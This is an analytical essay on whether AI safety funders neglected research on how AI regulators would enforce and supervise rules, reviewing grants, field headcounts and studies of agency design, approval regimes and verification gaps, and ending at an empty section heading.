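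The September 2026 post names four AI grants and their sums: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions; over $70 million for the safety laboratory Redwood Research; $68 million for Epoch AI; and the $10 million for the mathematicians. These grants total more than $308 million, nearly all of it for research, and were the most urgent giving in the organisation's history. So urgency does not always push a funder away from research. But all four grantees work on AI systems or track their progress, and none works on the government bodies that would oversee those systems.

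Coefficient Giving, however, described AI Governance and Policy in a job notice as its largest AI team. It also had teams for technical safety, for building the field's capacity and for special projects on short timelines. Even a full classification of recent governance grants would miss some, because funders don't publish every grant and are most likely to leave out the politically sensitive ones.

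### Placement

The 2024 call named eight training programmes as examples of what Open Philanthropy would fund. Two lead fairly directly into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks, and the Talos Fellowship prepares people for careers in European policy. A third, the Wilson Center's AI laboratory, teaches people who already work in policy. Three others, at the Center for the Governance of AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the research centre Constellation, host researchers or policy fellows. The last two are a BlueDot Impact course on AI governance and a series of workshops by the research group FAR AI.

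Open Philanthropy evidently liked such programmes, but at least half of the examples would be as likely to produce a researcher as an official. The call has no figures for how many people Horizon or Talos has placed, or how many of them went to a body that oversees AI.

The programmes for which Coefficient does publish numbers mostly serve technical researchers or beginners. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the summer programme that became MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The programme had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now admits several cohorts a year of around 100 each, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. BlueDot has trained more than 4,500 people, some of whom now work at the United Nations, the UK's AI institute and the big AI companies. Both programmes' figures combine people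 who joined governments, companies and nonprofits.

Berger uses the growth of MATS to argue that the benefits of early funding compound. The same argument would support early funding for a few scholars of regulation, who by now might have had students of their own. Placement and regulator research both take years to produce results, so a funder that cared only about the next vote in Congress would fund neither.

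### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe, whose organisation lobbied Congress, made the most direct attempt to measure what the US field was doing. In 2025 he used the websites of AI governance organisations, and some LinkedIn data, to sort their staff by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He split the time of managers and support staff between the two. He found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

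Only some of his choices favour his case. He left out three British organisations with 64 research posts between them, and adding those would raise the ratio to about 4.8. He also left out the ten people at his own Center for AI Policy, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and adding them would lower it to about 3.1. When he allowed for researchers who do some lobbying on the side, he still got nearly three to one. He had an obvious interest in the answer, as most of the large donors had just refused to fund his organisation, but no reasonable correction to his counts would put advocates ahead.

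The ratio favors research over advocacy, the opposite of what we would expect if funders had neglected research for advocacy. This counts against any version of the criticism that treats advocacy as the main rival of research. Green-Lowe concludes that the critics have it backwards.

The count is inconclusive because it leaves out most of the placement programmes, which the critics complain about most. Green-Lowe excluded government employees, who are not supposed to lobby, and all organisations that mainly recruit people, build the field, raise funds or run conferences. The count therefore also omits any fellows the programmes have placed in agencies. If those fellows and the staff who trained them numbered about 147, placement and advocacy together would match research, but their number is unknown. He also excluded professors not affiliated with a policy institute, though a specialist on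 regulators would probably work in a law school or a department of public administration.

A bigger difficulty is that Green-Lowe's research column has only one category. It counts a "policy analyst" who writes white papers recommending licences as a researcher, although those papers are policy proposals. It also counts someone who forecasts when AI will match human experts, and would count the rare person who studies how an inspector could check a model. The 202.5 researchers could include fifty people working on regulators or none. Rechecking his list would show how many, but he has not published it because many organisations in Washington prefer not to be known as worried about AI catastrophe. He says he will consider sharing it with people who write to him under their real names.

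### Levels removed, and eleven undrafted policies

Green-Lowe does say something about what kind of research it is. He ranks work by how many steps separate it from changing the incentives of AI companies:

| Levels removed | Kind of work | For example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Passing a law, prosecuting a company |
| 1 | Politics | Briefing legislators, organising a boycott |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing a bill, a regulation or an industry standard |
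| 3 | Commentary | Arguing about where a threshold for computing power should lie |
| 4 | Theory | Cataloguing the risks and benefits of openly released models |

Work further down the table helps only by making the people doing the work above it more effective, so its value depends on how many of those people there are. A construction crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two can't, because a slightly crooked grid hardly matters for the few houses they build. Since the country has fewer than 60 advocates, Green-Lowe sees little use for theorists. He would have perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the field drafting and most of the rest working in politics.

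Where regulator research falls in Green-Lowe's ranking depends on whether an agency exists. Before there is one, a study of how to set penalties is commentary on a law that may never pass, at level 3 or worse. Once there is one, its officials are at level 0 and can use the study without an advocate in between. The ranking is built around passing a law, so it undervalues research that regulators would use. It does explain why someone focused on the next bill would find the subject remote.

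His catalogue of neglected policies is better evidence about the quality of the research. He lists eleven ideas that, as far as he knew, nobody had adequately worked out. They are:

- a clause committing AI companies to share windfall profits
- a waiver that would let companies discuss safety standards without breaking antitrust law
- strict liability for harm caused by AI
- visas for AI researchers
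- compulsory insurance
- earmarked public grants for safety research
- an international crisis hotline
- monitoring of large clusters of computing power
- limits on autonomous weapons
- enforcement of voluntary industry standards
- guaranteed access to models for outside researchers

"Undrafted" is a bit strong for some of these. California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, would have adjusted liability law, and a US senator had introduced a bill requiring certain chips to verify their location. But the gaps Green-Lowe describes are often ones that a regulator would have to fill. On monitoring computing power, researchers had worked out how often inspections would be needed, but nobody had settled who would inspect, what the penalties would be, or how much new chip features would cost and who would pay for them. Green-Lowe concedes that his own organisation wanted a legal minimum for insurance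 but never found a satisfactory figure. The hotline needs staff with defined powers, and someone has to decide which outside researchers qualify and what conditions a company may impose on them. On a generous reading, five of the eleven (these four and the industry standards) raise questions about a regulator or something like one, and the other six mostly need legal drafting.

One reader replied that a field should have many more ideas than drafts, since some policies that look promising might turn out to be harmful or impractical, and a good process filters ideas at each stage. Green-Lowe agreed, but objected to how the field spent its time. He thought that having an idea should be quick and that drafting was the hard part, yet the field seemed to put more effort into ideas than into drafting.

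If Green-Lowe is right, funders paid for plenty of general ideas but few proposals that anyone could enact. That would undercut the second premise, which counts detailed policy proposals among the things they funded too heavily. The shortage would have begun with the proposals themselves, a step earlier than the critics think. If people in the field rarely got as far as deciding which department would house an agency, they probably hadn't studied how its staff would collect evidence.

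Green-Lowe's own experience suggests that drafting can itself lead to research on regulators. When his organisation showed its model bill to congressional staff, they often asked which department would run the proposed office, so the team had to study how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology seemed the obvious home, but its employees told the team that it was not a regulatory agency and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. The team concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. This was a finding about agency design, and Green-Lowe says no literature review would have replaced the interviews behind it. Yet in his count, the people who did this work would be listed as advocates, if they were included at all.

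### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025. In two years its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, organised eight briefings and written a model law requiring a licence for frontier AI. After it closed, a former employee complained that many funders acted as though transformative AI were still decades away, and asked how it could be wise to put nearly everything into more research if there was a real chance of such AI within five years.

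Unlike the critics who think donors were in too much of a hurry, this group thinks they were not in nearly enough of one. The former employee's evidence is the share of AI safety money that goes to direct advocacy, with a best guess of 2.5 percent, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year. These estimates are uncertain. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the 2025 total nearer $550 million, which would reduce the advocacy figure to about $14 million at the same share, and donors often keep political grants private. Even at several times that level, advocacy would be a small part of the field. Training followed a similar pattern, with more than ten fellowships aimed at research and none at advocacy.

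The smaller funders differed in whether they supported lobbying groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had paid for the Center for AI Policy and several others. The Future of Life Institute has its own lobbying arm and had recently given money to another group, Encode. Founders Pledge did not fund such groups, and Longview had published no grants to them, although it doesn't publish most of its grants. Open Philanthropy had one listed grant, to Americans for Responsible Innovation. US tax law accounts for some of this caution. Gifts to organisations that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible, and many foundations can't make them at all, regardless of what donors believe about timelines.

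The closure is also poor evidence of what funders believed, because they had ordinary reasons to turn the organisation down. The former employee admits that it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members to disagreements over direction. People who knew the funders said these faults mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. But the complaint fits the dates in Coefficient's documents. In March 2026, months after the Center for AI Policy had shut down, Berger was still describing serious attention to short timelines as recent.

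According to the former employee, no other advocacy group was still revising a complete legislative framework of that strength. So this group, which closed for lack of money, was one of the few teams that had been forced to work out where an AI regulator would sit and what powers it would have.

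## Research on AI regulators that was done anyway, and who paid for it

Scholars were writing about AI agencies before the Center for AI Policy's staff began asking people in Washington where to house one. If those scholars wrote enough about the right things, then premise 3 (that regulator research was thin) is wrong, whatever donors were doing at the time. Good studies funded by others would limit the harm that donors' neglect could do, but they wouldn't show that donors had taken an interest in the subject.

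### A European agency on paper

In *Foundations for the future* (2021), Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, asked how governments should design new institutions for AI. Stix was writing five months after the European Commission published its draft AI Act, which gave work to existing market authorities and to new bodies that would test and certify AI systems, but did not create a single European agency. Stix thought such an agency could well appear within ten years. It was a good subject for research because it was likely enough to be worth the effort and far enough away that people could still change the plans.

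Her case for starting early comes from political science. Institutions are hard to change once they exist, and in an emergency governments tend to use whatever bodies and laws they already have. Early choices about an AI agency therefore limit what a government can do about AI years later. The critics' fifth premise, that thin research did harm, relies on much the same idea.

She divides the design into purpose, geography (who belongs to the institution and how far its powers reach) and capacity (its people and infrastructure). An institution's purpose can be to coordinate, analyse, develop or investigate, and she imagines a European AI Agency in these roles. As a coordinator, it would have the EU's 27 member states as its founding members. That would avoid arguments about who may join, but so many members would be slow to react to a crisis, and the agency would spread itself too thin unless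 its founders kept its remit narrow. A coordinator is also less neutral than it looks, because its founders choose its first priorities, and projects that don't fit the majority's position lose support.

These are questions of agency design, and Stix answers them with lists of benefits and drawbacks. She makes no recommendation and presents no data on how existing agencies performed in each role. An official could use the paper as a checklist but wouldn't learn how many investigators to hire. The EU had an AI Office by 2024, which left much less time to improve on the checklist than she had expected.

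### Checking whether agencies obeyed

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether US federal agencies had followed three laws that already bound them: a 2019 executive order on AI leadership, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split these into 45 separate instructions (an agency "shall publish" this or "shall review" that). In October and November 2022 they searched public records for signs that someone had carried out each one. Where an instruction was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

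They could confirm that agencies had carried out 27 percent of the instructions. Agencies had missed the deadline on another 16 percent, and for the remaining 58 percent they couldn't tell from the public record. (The paper gives 11 as the number confirmed, but 27 percent of 45 is 12, and only 12 makes the three groups add up to 45. The "fewer than 40 percent" in its abstract is true but makes the confirmed share sound higher than it was.) Agencies did worst on the AI in Government Act, meeting none of its four requirements with deadlines, one of which was to estimate how many AI staff each agency would need.

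The part most relevant to regulators concerns a White House budget office memorandum that came out about 16 months late. It required each agency with regulatory powers to publish a plan listing the statutes that let it regulate AI, the information it already collected from companies, and any rules it intended to write. Neither the order nor the memorandum specified which agencies this covered. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee, got no answer, and drew up their own list of 41.

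Five of the 41 agencies had published a plan by November 2022, eighteen months after the deadline. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services found 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and listed four regulatory actions it was planning. The Commerce Department, where the Center for AI Policy later wanted to put a new office, published no plan. In 2022, a legislator could not have learned from the agencies which of them could regulate AI, and with what powers.

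The team also looked for the inventories of AI uses that the 2020 order required. Counting sub-agencies separately, they found:

| Agencies examined | Number | Without an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those already known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

An agency without an inventory might have no AI to report. The last row addresses that objection, and the later team could include it only because the 2020 report to the Administrative Conference had recorded which agencies were using AI. That inventory was slow to compile, but it let the later team do its own search in weeks.

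Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a lack of capacity (too few experts and too little committed leadership). The evidence for vagueness is stronger, because the researchers kept running into it themselves. The lack of capacity is more of an inference, because they worked from published documents and did not measure agencies' staff or skills. They acknowledge other possible explanations. The 2020 order came out in December, when President Trump was about to leave office, so agencies may have expected it to lapse. The weather and oceans agency, NOAA, supplied 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 reported uses of AI, and it may have been advertising its work to win a bigger budget. Little comparable research exists on laws unrelated to AI, so it is unclear whether agencies carry out AI mandates any worse than others.

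Their advice would still help anyone writing a law for AI companies. A mandate should say who has to comply, what counts as AI, and how to interpret silence, so that if a developer files no incident reports for a year, the regulator knows whether it had no incidents or didn't report them. The study also seems to have had some effect. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the team released its results in December 2022, though some may have been about to do so anyway.

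The part on the 41 plans counts as research on regulators because it is about whether regulators know their own powers. The part on inventories is about whether agencies obey the White House, which is a different problem from whether companies obey an agency. An AI company has lawyers and a commercial reason to withhold information, whereas most of these agencies seem to have fallen short because they were confused or busy.

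### Approval borrowed from drugs and aircraft

In 2023 and 2024 the most popular design was approval regulation, under which a company can't sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. American drug law works this way. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both supported something similar in Senate testimony, so researchers naturally asked what would carry over from drugs to AI.

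AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, discussed with a group of experts whether AI could be regulated the way the FDA regulates drugs, and published its analysis in 2024. The FDA has power over drug companies because they can't market a drug without its approval, and AI has no equivalent requirement. The closest thing is a certification scheme for cloud services that hold federal data, which covers a small part of the market. It is also hard to define who is in the AI market. If every company that builds an AI system for its own use counts, then Walmart is an AI company. The 2023 executive order avoided the problem by setting a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which excluded every system then in operation.

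The institute also lists powers that an AI agency might copy. The FDA can ban a person from the industry for falsifying records, and it can have goods stopped at the border if they appear to break the rules. The Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies for a general study without suspecting anyone of a crime. The list is useful groundwork, but some of these powers would work poorly for AI. A model on a foreign server, for example, can reach American customers without passing through a port where officials could stop it.

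The most practical part concerns the courts. For decades, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Two years earlier, it had ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle questions of vast economic and political significance. A law on AI will always be somewhat unclear, because it has to keep working as the technology changes. AI Now advises writing into the statute that the agency may interpret its unclear terms and settle major questions. Even then, a court could find that Congress had given away too much of its own power.

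The FDA's budget is also a warning. By one 2022 estimate, fees from the companies it reviews pay for 65 percent of its work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it spent the money, which gives them some leverage. An AI agency funded by fees would have far fewer companies to charge, so each would probably have more leverage.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out the procedure in more detail. Cole Salvador was an undergraduate at Harvard, and he took most of his scheme from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would run like this:

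1. **Before training.** A developer planning to use more than some amount of computing power (he tentatively suggests 10²⁶ operations) applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable and the security measures, and forecasts what the model will be able to do at several points along the way.
2. **During training.** The regulator checks those forecasts against tests of the unfinished model. Meanwhile it writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
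3. **After training.** The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and decides.
4. **After release.** The developer may offer the model only under stated conditions, and the regulator watches for incidents.

Salvador presents the forecasts as his own idea, and they are the best part of the scheme. A regulator can use them to judge how well a developer understands its model. If the model keeps surprising its developer, that is a bad sign, whether or not any particular ability is dangerous.

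In his view, nobody was likely to write a good plan of experiments without much better methods of testing, and nobody had yet drawn up the conditions that a model must meet to be safe to release. He calls both problems urgent. He also worries that a company could skip approval by using a model only inside the firm. He rejects Hadfield's regulatory markets, in which licensed private firms would do the regulating, because a few developers starting a few projects a year could hardly keep several private regulators in business, a problem Hadfield and Clark had raised themselves. He also thinks a model is too valuable to hand over to a small private firm.

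Salvador thanks Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, whose *An FDA for AI* covers the same ground. *Certified Safe* relies on them for the point that agencies overseeing particular uses of AI have too little access to the underlying model to judge its safety. Carpenter published a long book on the FDA in 2010, and in 2024 he also wrote a paper for the Harvard Kennedy School on the pitfalls of approving frontier AI. So at least one expert on a real regulator turned to AI when the subject became prominent.

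AI Now and Salvador, like Stix, reason from what other agencies do. Neither tested any step of the process, for instance by having a developer and stand-in officials argue over a list of requirements for an existing model. Such an exercise would quickly show whether the two sides could agree on what an experiment had proved.

### Principles first, rules later

A new regulator also has to decide how precise its requirements should be while it still knows little. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *From Principles to Rules*. Most of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford.

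A principle might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while a rule might require them to test each model with a named procedure. Rules are easier to enforce, and companies know what they must do, but rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but cost more to enforce, because someone has to judge each case. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a sliding scale and apply it to nine safety practices, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. For each practice, they suggest how precise the legislation, the regulator's own rules and the voluntary standards should be.

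They recommend starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. More rules can come later, as people learn which safety practices work. This sequence is sensible and fits the finding by Guha and colleagues that agreed tests and standards didn't exist yet.

Schuett and colleagues list the seven assumptions behind their argument, so it is easy to see where it might fail. One is that regulators have little expertise and information. Another is that regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues reconcile the two by saying that judging is much easier than specifying, and that an official can call in outside experts. This seems right when a company's safety argument has an obvious flaw, but less so when the dispute is about whether a test would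 have caught a dangerous ability, because an official who could settle that could probably have written the test. The main historical case they mention, American nuclear regulation, went the other way, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and moving towards principles later. They say that this order suits a field where people already know which safety measures work.

Their plan depends heavily on the third recommendation, to build capacity. Regulation by principles is close to self-regulation if the regulator can't judge how companies apply them. But the chapter is about the form of the requirements, and it doesn't work out how many people that judgment would take, what to pay them, or what access they would need. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the academic debate has just begun, and their open questions include how to define who is covered, how to enforce the requirements,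 and "new models of supervision". So in 2024, some of the people closest to the AI safety funders' network regarded enforcement and supervision as largely unstudied, which supports premise 3 better than most of what the critics have written.

### Laws that assumed tools nobody had

A regulator with clear powers and well-chosen rules still has to check whether companies obey. *Position*, a 2024 paper by Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder, Ben Bucknall and Trond Arne Undheim, compared policy texts with the technical research they depend on. The texts were the EU's AI Act, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the 2023 US executive order on AI, and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media.

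They found a mismatch in every area they looked at:

- **Computing power.** Under the EU's act, a developer must notify the Commission when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Nobody had a way to verify that someone was training a large model, so the Commission would depend on developers to come forward.
- **Tests.** The EU and the United States both wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities. For many risks no test existed, and where one did, researchers were unsure how far to trust it.
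- **Personal data.** The Chinese rules on synthetic media require providers to protect personal information. Hostile prompts could make language models reveal it, and no robust defence was available.
- **Users' control.** The American blueprint says that people should have a say in how others use data about them. But an outsider without access to a model's inner workings can hardly find out what data went into it.

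The four researchers were arguing for more work in their own field and for more technical people in government, so they had an interest in finding gaps. But their examples are specific enough to check, and a computer scientist could refute one by naming a tool they had said was missing. Some of the examples are probably out of date, because testing has improved a lot since June 2024. Verification has improved less. In his March 2026 Technology Policy Institute paper, Wallsten still called it immature, although it was growing fast, and he described the schemes for inspecting model weights and data centres as proposals rather than proven systems.

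This gap is awkward for the critics as well as the funders. The Commission could not have learned from more studies of agency design whether someone was training a large model. That takes engineering, and the AI safety funders were paying for some of it. In its 2024 call, Open Philanthropy gave research on model evaluations and on chips with built-in controls as examples of what it wanted, and *Position* mentions such chips as a possible remedy. The charge of neglect is therefore weaker on technical capacity than on enforcement.

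### What small teams added by 2026

Wallsten's paper is also the best guide to later work, since he had to survey the field to argue that it needed a new institute. Several of the studies he cites are empirical:

- Wang and colleagues scored whether companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Results varied between firms, and went with when a firm had signed.
- Coggins and colleagues analysed OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities and found that the chief executive could override a safety decision.
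- Schuett compared the frontier developers with the nuclear and aviation industries and found that they lacked internal checks that are standard there.
- The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, studied reports that companies filed under a voluntary international code. Larger firms had more sophisticated ways of managing risk.

An AI regulator would want all of this because it describes the companies the regulator would face, but none of it describes the regulator itself. Much of the conceptual work on Wallsten's list doesn't either. In 2023 a GovAI report proposed an international AI organisation modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are. The Institute for Law & AI published a review of models for international AI institutions and a study of how analogies with nuclear weapons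 or aviation can mislead. These works mostly concern treaties, or private companies acting as checkpoints, and would offer little to an official who wants to know how to run an inspection or set a fine.

The absence of studies of inspectors from Wallsten's list proves less than it seems to, because he wasn't looking for them and would have missed some. He deliberately restricts himself to the development of frontier models and the rivalry between states, and he thinks ordinary rules for particular uses of AI can rely on existing laws and tools. When he claims that no existing body does the research, he means that no single institution combines long-term basic research, technical skill, independence and stable money. He says that GovAI, CSET and parts of RAND do valuable work on pieces of the problem, but that they have other missions and depend on short grants.

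He does make one point that applies directly to regulators, which is that institutions drift towards what they can measure. His example is the national AI safety institutes, which test models because testing produces results they can report. The research may have drifted the same way, with plenty of attention to what a model can do and much less to what an agency should do about it.

### Who paid

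These are the main works on regulators, with the institutions behind them:

| Date | Work | Question | Method | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Stix | What should a new AI agency be for? | Conceptual, using an imagined European agency | Eindhoven University of Technology |
| 2023 | Lawrence and colleagues | Did agencies carry out AI duties already in law? | Search of public records on 45 duties and up to 220 agencies | Stanford |
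| 2024 | AI Now Institute | What would an FDA for AI need? | Expert discussion and legal analysis | AI Now Institute |
| 2024 | *Certified Safe* | How would approval work, step by step? | Scheme adapted from aircraft certification | University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory |
| 2024 | Schuett and colleagues | How precise should requirements be? | Conceptual framework applied to nine practices | GovAI, Center for a New American Security, RAND, Oxford |
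| 2024 | *Position* | Do the tools that laws rely on exist? | Comparison of policy texts with technical research | Stanford, London School of Economics, GovAI, Oxford |

The acknowledgements only partly show who paid for this research. Salvador credits the Existential Risk Laboratory with funding his report. The laboratory shares the concerns of the AI safety funders, but it is part of a university, not a philanthropy. Schuett and colleagues thank twenty people and no funder. But Open Philanthropy's 2024 call cited GovAI's programme as an example of what it would support, the Center for a New American Security had received four of Open Philanthropy's first 37 governance grants, and Coefficient Giving counts RAND's policy research on chips and models among its successes. The funders had probably helped to pay for this research without choosing its subject. Counting grants by topic misses research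 of this kind, so the count of early grants probably understates what Open Philanthropy supported.

Lawrence and colleagues also thank only individuals in their acknowledgements, and nothing there points to AI safety money. They first released the study through two Stanford centres. Lawrence is also the second author of Guha and colleagues' article, so two of the most thorough studies of whether the American government could carry out AI policy share an author. This work supports the reply that the research happened anyway, but that reply would be much weaker if a few people at Stanford had been interested in something else.

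Of the six works, only the Stanford study collected new data on how agencies behave. *Position* is empirical in a looser sense, because it checks laws against technical literature. The other four reason from principles, the law or other industries. They include the two works with the clearest links to AI safety funders, Schuett and colleagues and *Certified Safe*. These six are prominent works rather than a full survey, so the pattern could be partly chance, but it matches the call for proposals, which welcomed studies of implementation and gave almost none as examples.

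The Stanford study also casts some doubt on the idea that research on regulators is too slow to do when time is short. Lawrence and colleagues did their systematic search between late October and mid-November 2022 and released their findings that December. The three of them produced the best data in the table using a good list of agencies and a web browser. A donor who believed that transformative AI was three years away could have paid for a similar study every few months.

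## Whether urgency or something else explains the gap

By 2026, research on AI regulators included plenty of work on how to test models but little on enforcement or supervision. Premise 4 is that urgency caused this gap. But the same gap would appear if funders doubted that regulation helps, knew few administrative lawyers, or received no applications from people with the right training.

### What crowding out requires

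An activity is crowded out when it shrinks because money or people went to something else. The claim that urgency crowded out research on AI regulators therefore assumes that money or people were limited and that more of this research would otherwise have happened.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, use two imaginary researchers, Alice and Bob, to explain how these funders think about counterfactuals. If Bob would have done Alice's study anyway, paying Alice achieves much less than the study is worth. The same reasoning applies to losses. A fellowship that places Alice in a Senate office crowds out research on regulators only if she would otherwise have done that research and nobody else does it in her place. If she would otherwise have joined an AI company, the fellowship does not reduce research on regulators.

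Money doesn't seem to be the limited resource. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 post, Muehlhauser wrote that yearly spending on governance varied with staff time and especially with which opportunities turned up. Open Philanthropy (2024) announced that it had revised its priorities to expand its work on catastrophic risks, and its AI spending more than doubled the following year. A funder in that position can pay for a fellowship without giving up a study of inspections.

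People were scarcer. Campos and Schiff write that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the field shifted much of its attention from technical research to policy, and its few experts faced a surge of opportunities and demands. Someone who could have spent 2023 studying enforcement may have spent it briefing officials. Grantmakers were short of time too, as the 2024 call showed.

Campos and Schiff also suggest why speed might discourage slow projects in particular. A breakthrough can make a research direction or a policy solution obsolete, so donors may hesitate to commit money for years. Campos and Schiff offer this only as a possibility, without data, and it doesn't fit the gap very well. A measurement of what a model can do is out of date within months, while a study of what evidence courts accept from an agency should outlast several generations of models. A donor who worried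 only about obsolescence would have preferred the study of courts. Short timelines are a better explanation because they make lasting usefulness count for less.

### Doubt about whether regulation helps

Muehlhauser's doubt in 2020 about tighter regulation in the United States and Europe was that it might hand an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called such doubt "sign uncertainty", because the funder doesn't know whether the effect has a plus or a minus in front of it. His example compares two grants of $1 million each:

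| Grant | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might achieve nothing | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Might do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

For the grant that might do harm, the expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. This grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt, but only half as good a use of the money as the other grant. A funder that pays at most $40,000 per unit would refuse it and make the other. Muehlhauser added that he ran into this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment research, so the argument also favors funding technical work.

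This is a strong reason not to campaign for regulation, but a weaker one not to study it. Suppose that a law has the same odds as the riskier grant, a 40% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad, and that a study makes the agency a tenth better at carrying it out. The study adds 10 units if the law is good and subtracts 10 if it is bad, so it is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. If the study also shows officials where the law backfires, so that it removes 10 units of harm in the bad case, it is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. Sign uncertainty is therefore a much smaller problem for regulator research that can find that a law won't work than it is for advocacy.

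The essay *Radical Optionality* responds to this doubt by proposing that the government avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. That capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare. In Muehlhauser's terms, officials who could find out which case they were in would go ahead in the good one and hold back in the harmful one. That would raise the expected benefit from 20 units back to 40, minus the cost of the capacity. The strategy depends on officials finding out in time and on a capable agency leaving companies alone when it has no good reason to act, and neither is guaranteed. Still, a funder in doubt about regulation could have funded this capacity as well as more research on whether regulation is good.

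Sign uncertainty may explain some of the gap, since Open Philanthropy was still paying to reduce it in late 2022, when it commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people that October and November and received 107 responses. The survey asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals, and it described a lack of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field. The summary of results is available only to people who request access, so outsiders can't easily check whether any of the 53 goals was about how regulators work.

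*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, April 2023) listed a dozen goals that Muehlhauser thought would probably help. He still believed that the United States generally over-regulates, but he argued that "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" is justified when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of something as bad as human extinction. He called these opinions tentative and his own, not Open Philanthropy's, but he directed its governance grants, and his main stated objection to working on regulation had weakened. The call for proposals that Open Philanthropy opened the next year still included almost no examples of research on regulators, which suggests that uncertainty about whether regulation would help or harm was not the only obstacle.

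A narrower doubt, about regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks, lasted longer. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they were typically sceptical of such regulation and often found proposed rules on smaller harms "overly restrictive". Open Philanthropy's 2024 call had already excluded governance work that wasn't likely to be highly relevant to a global catastrophe. But the agencies with any record of overseeing AI dealt with things like medical devices and hiring software. A scholar who wanted data on how officials catch violations would have gone to them, and then had to persuade Open Philanthropy that the lessons applied to frontier models. This requirement would have excluded some of the most useful research on regulators even if nobody had expected transformative AI until 2070.

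### Computer scientists and lawyers

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes two groups who write the rules for AI and rarely share a vocabulary. Safety researchers mostly trained in computer science or engineering, and ask how a system fails, what counts as a good test, and how to measure risk before release. Scholars of AI regulation mostly trained in law, and ask who is responsible for harm, what process people are owed, and how they can challenge a decision.

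The distance shows in the laws. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust, and subject to human oversight, but leaves it to technical standards to settle what a company should do if people can't effectively oversee the most accurate system. The 2023 US executive order had detailed provisions on testing models for dangerous abilities, but didn't specify how a bad result would affect a company's liability if its model caused harm.

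Many of the missing studies require knowledge of both testing and law. Few people understand both a test and the rules of evidence well enough to decide whether its result proves a violation. A shortage of such people fits the lopsided research better than urgency does. Urgency would discourage slow work of every kind, whereas this shortage would leave plenty of research on testing and on rights but little on how an agency would use a test.

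The article's evidence comes from legal texts, though, not from a count of researchers or grants. Legal and technical work can also be combined. In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines on employment tests that drew on both law and statistics. The guidelines told employers how to compare pass rates between groups, what difference counted as a problem, and what kind of study showed that a test predicted job performance. *Position* likewise compared laws with the technical literature in 2024. Just Security suggests that research funders could ask grantees to produce frameworks that both fields can use. A funder that noticed the gap between the fields could therefore have paid for work to narrow it, which leaves the question of why AI safety funders seldom did.

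The funders' backgrounds may explain part of the gap. Campos and Schiff trace the field to communities that first treated AI risk as a technical problem for researchers to solve. They also describe how hard it is to hire grantmakers with advanced technical skills, and how often grantmakers rely on outside experts for narrow fields. A grantmaker from those communities would probably know experts on the inner workings of neural networks but might not know any specialists in administrative law.

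### Few applicants, and applications that are hard to judge

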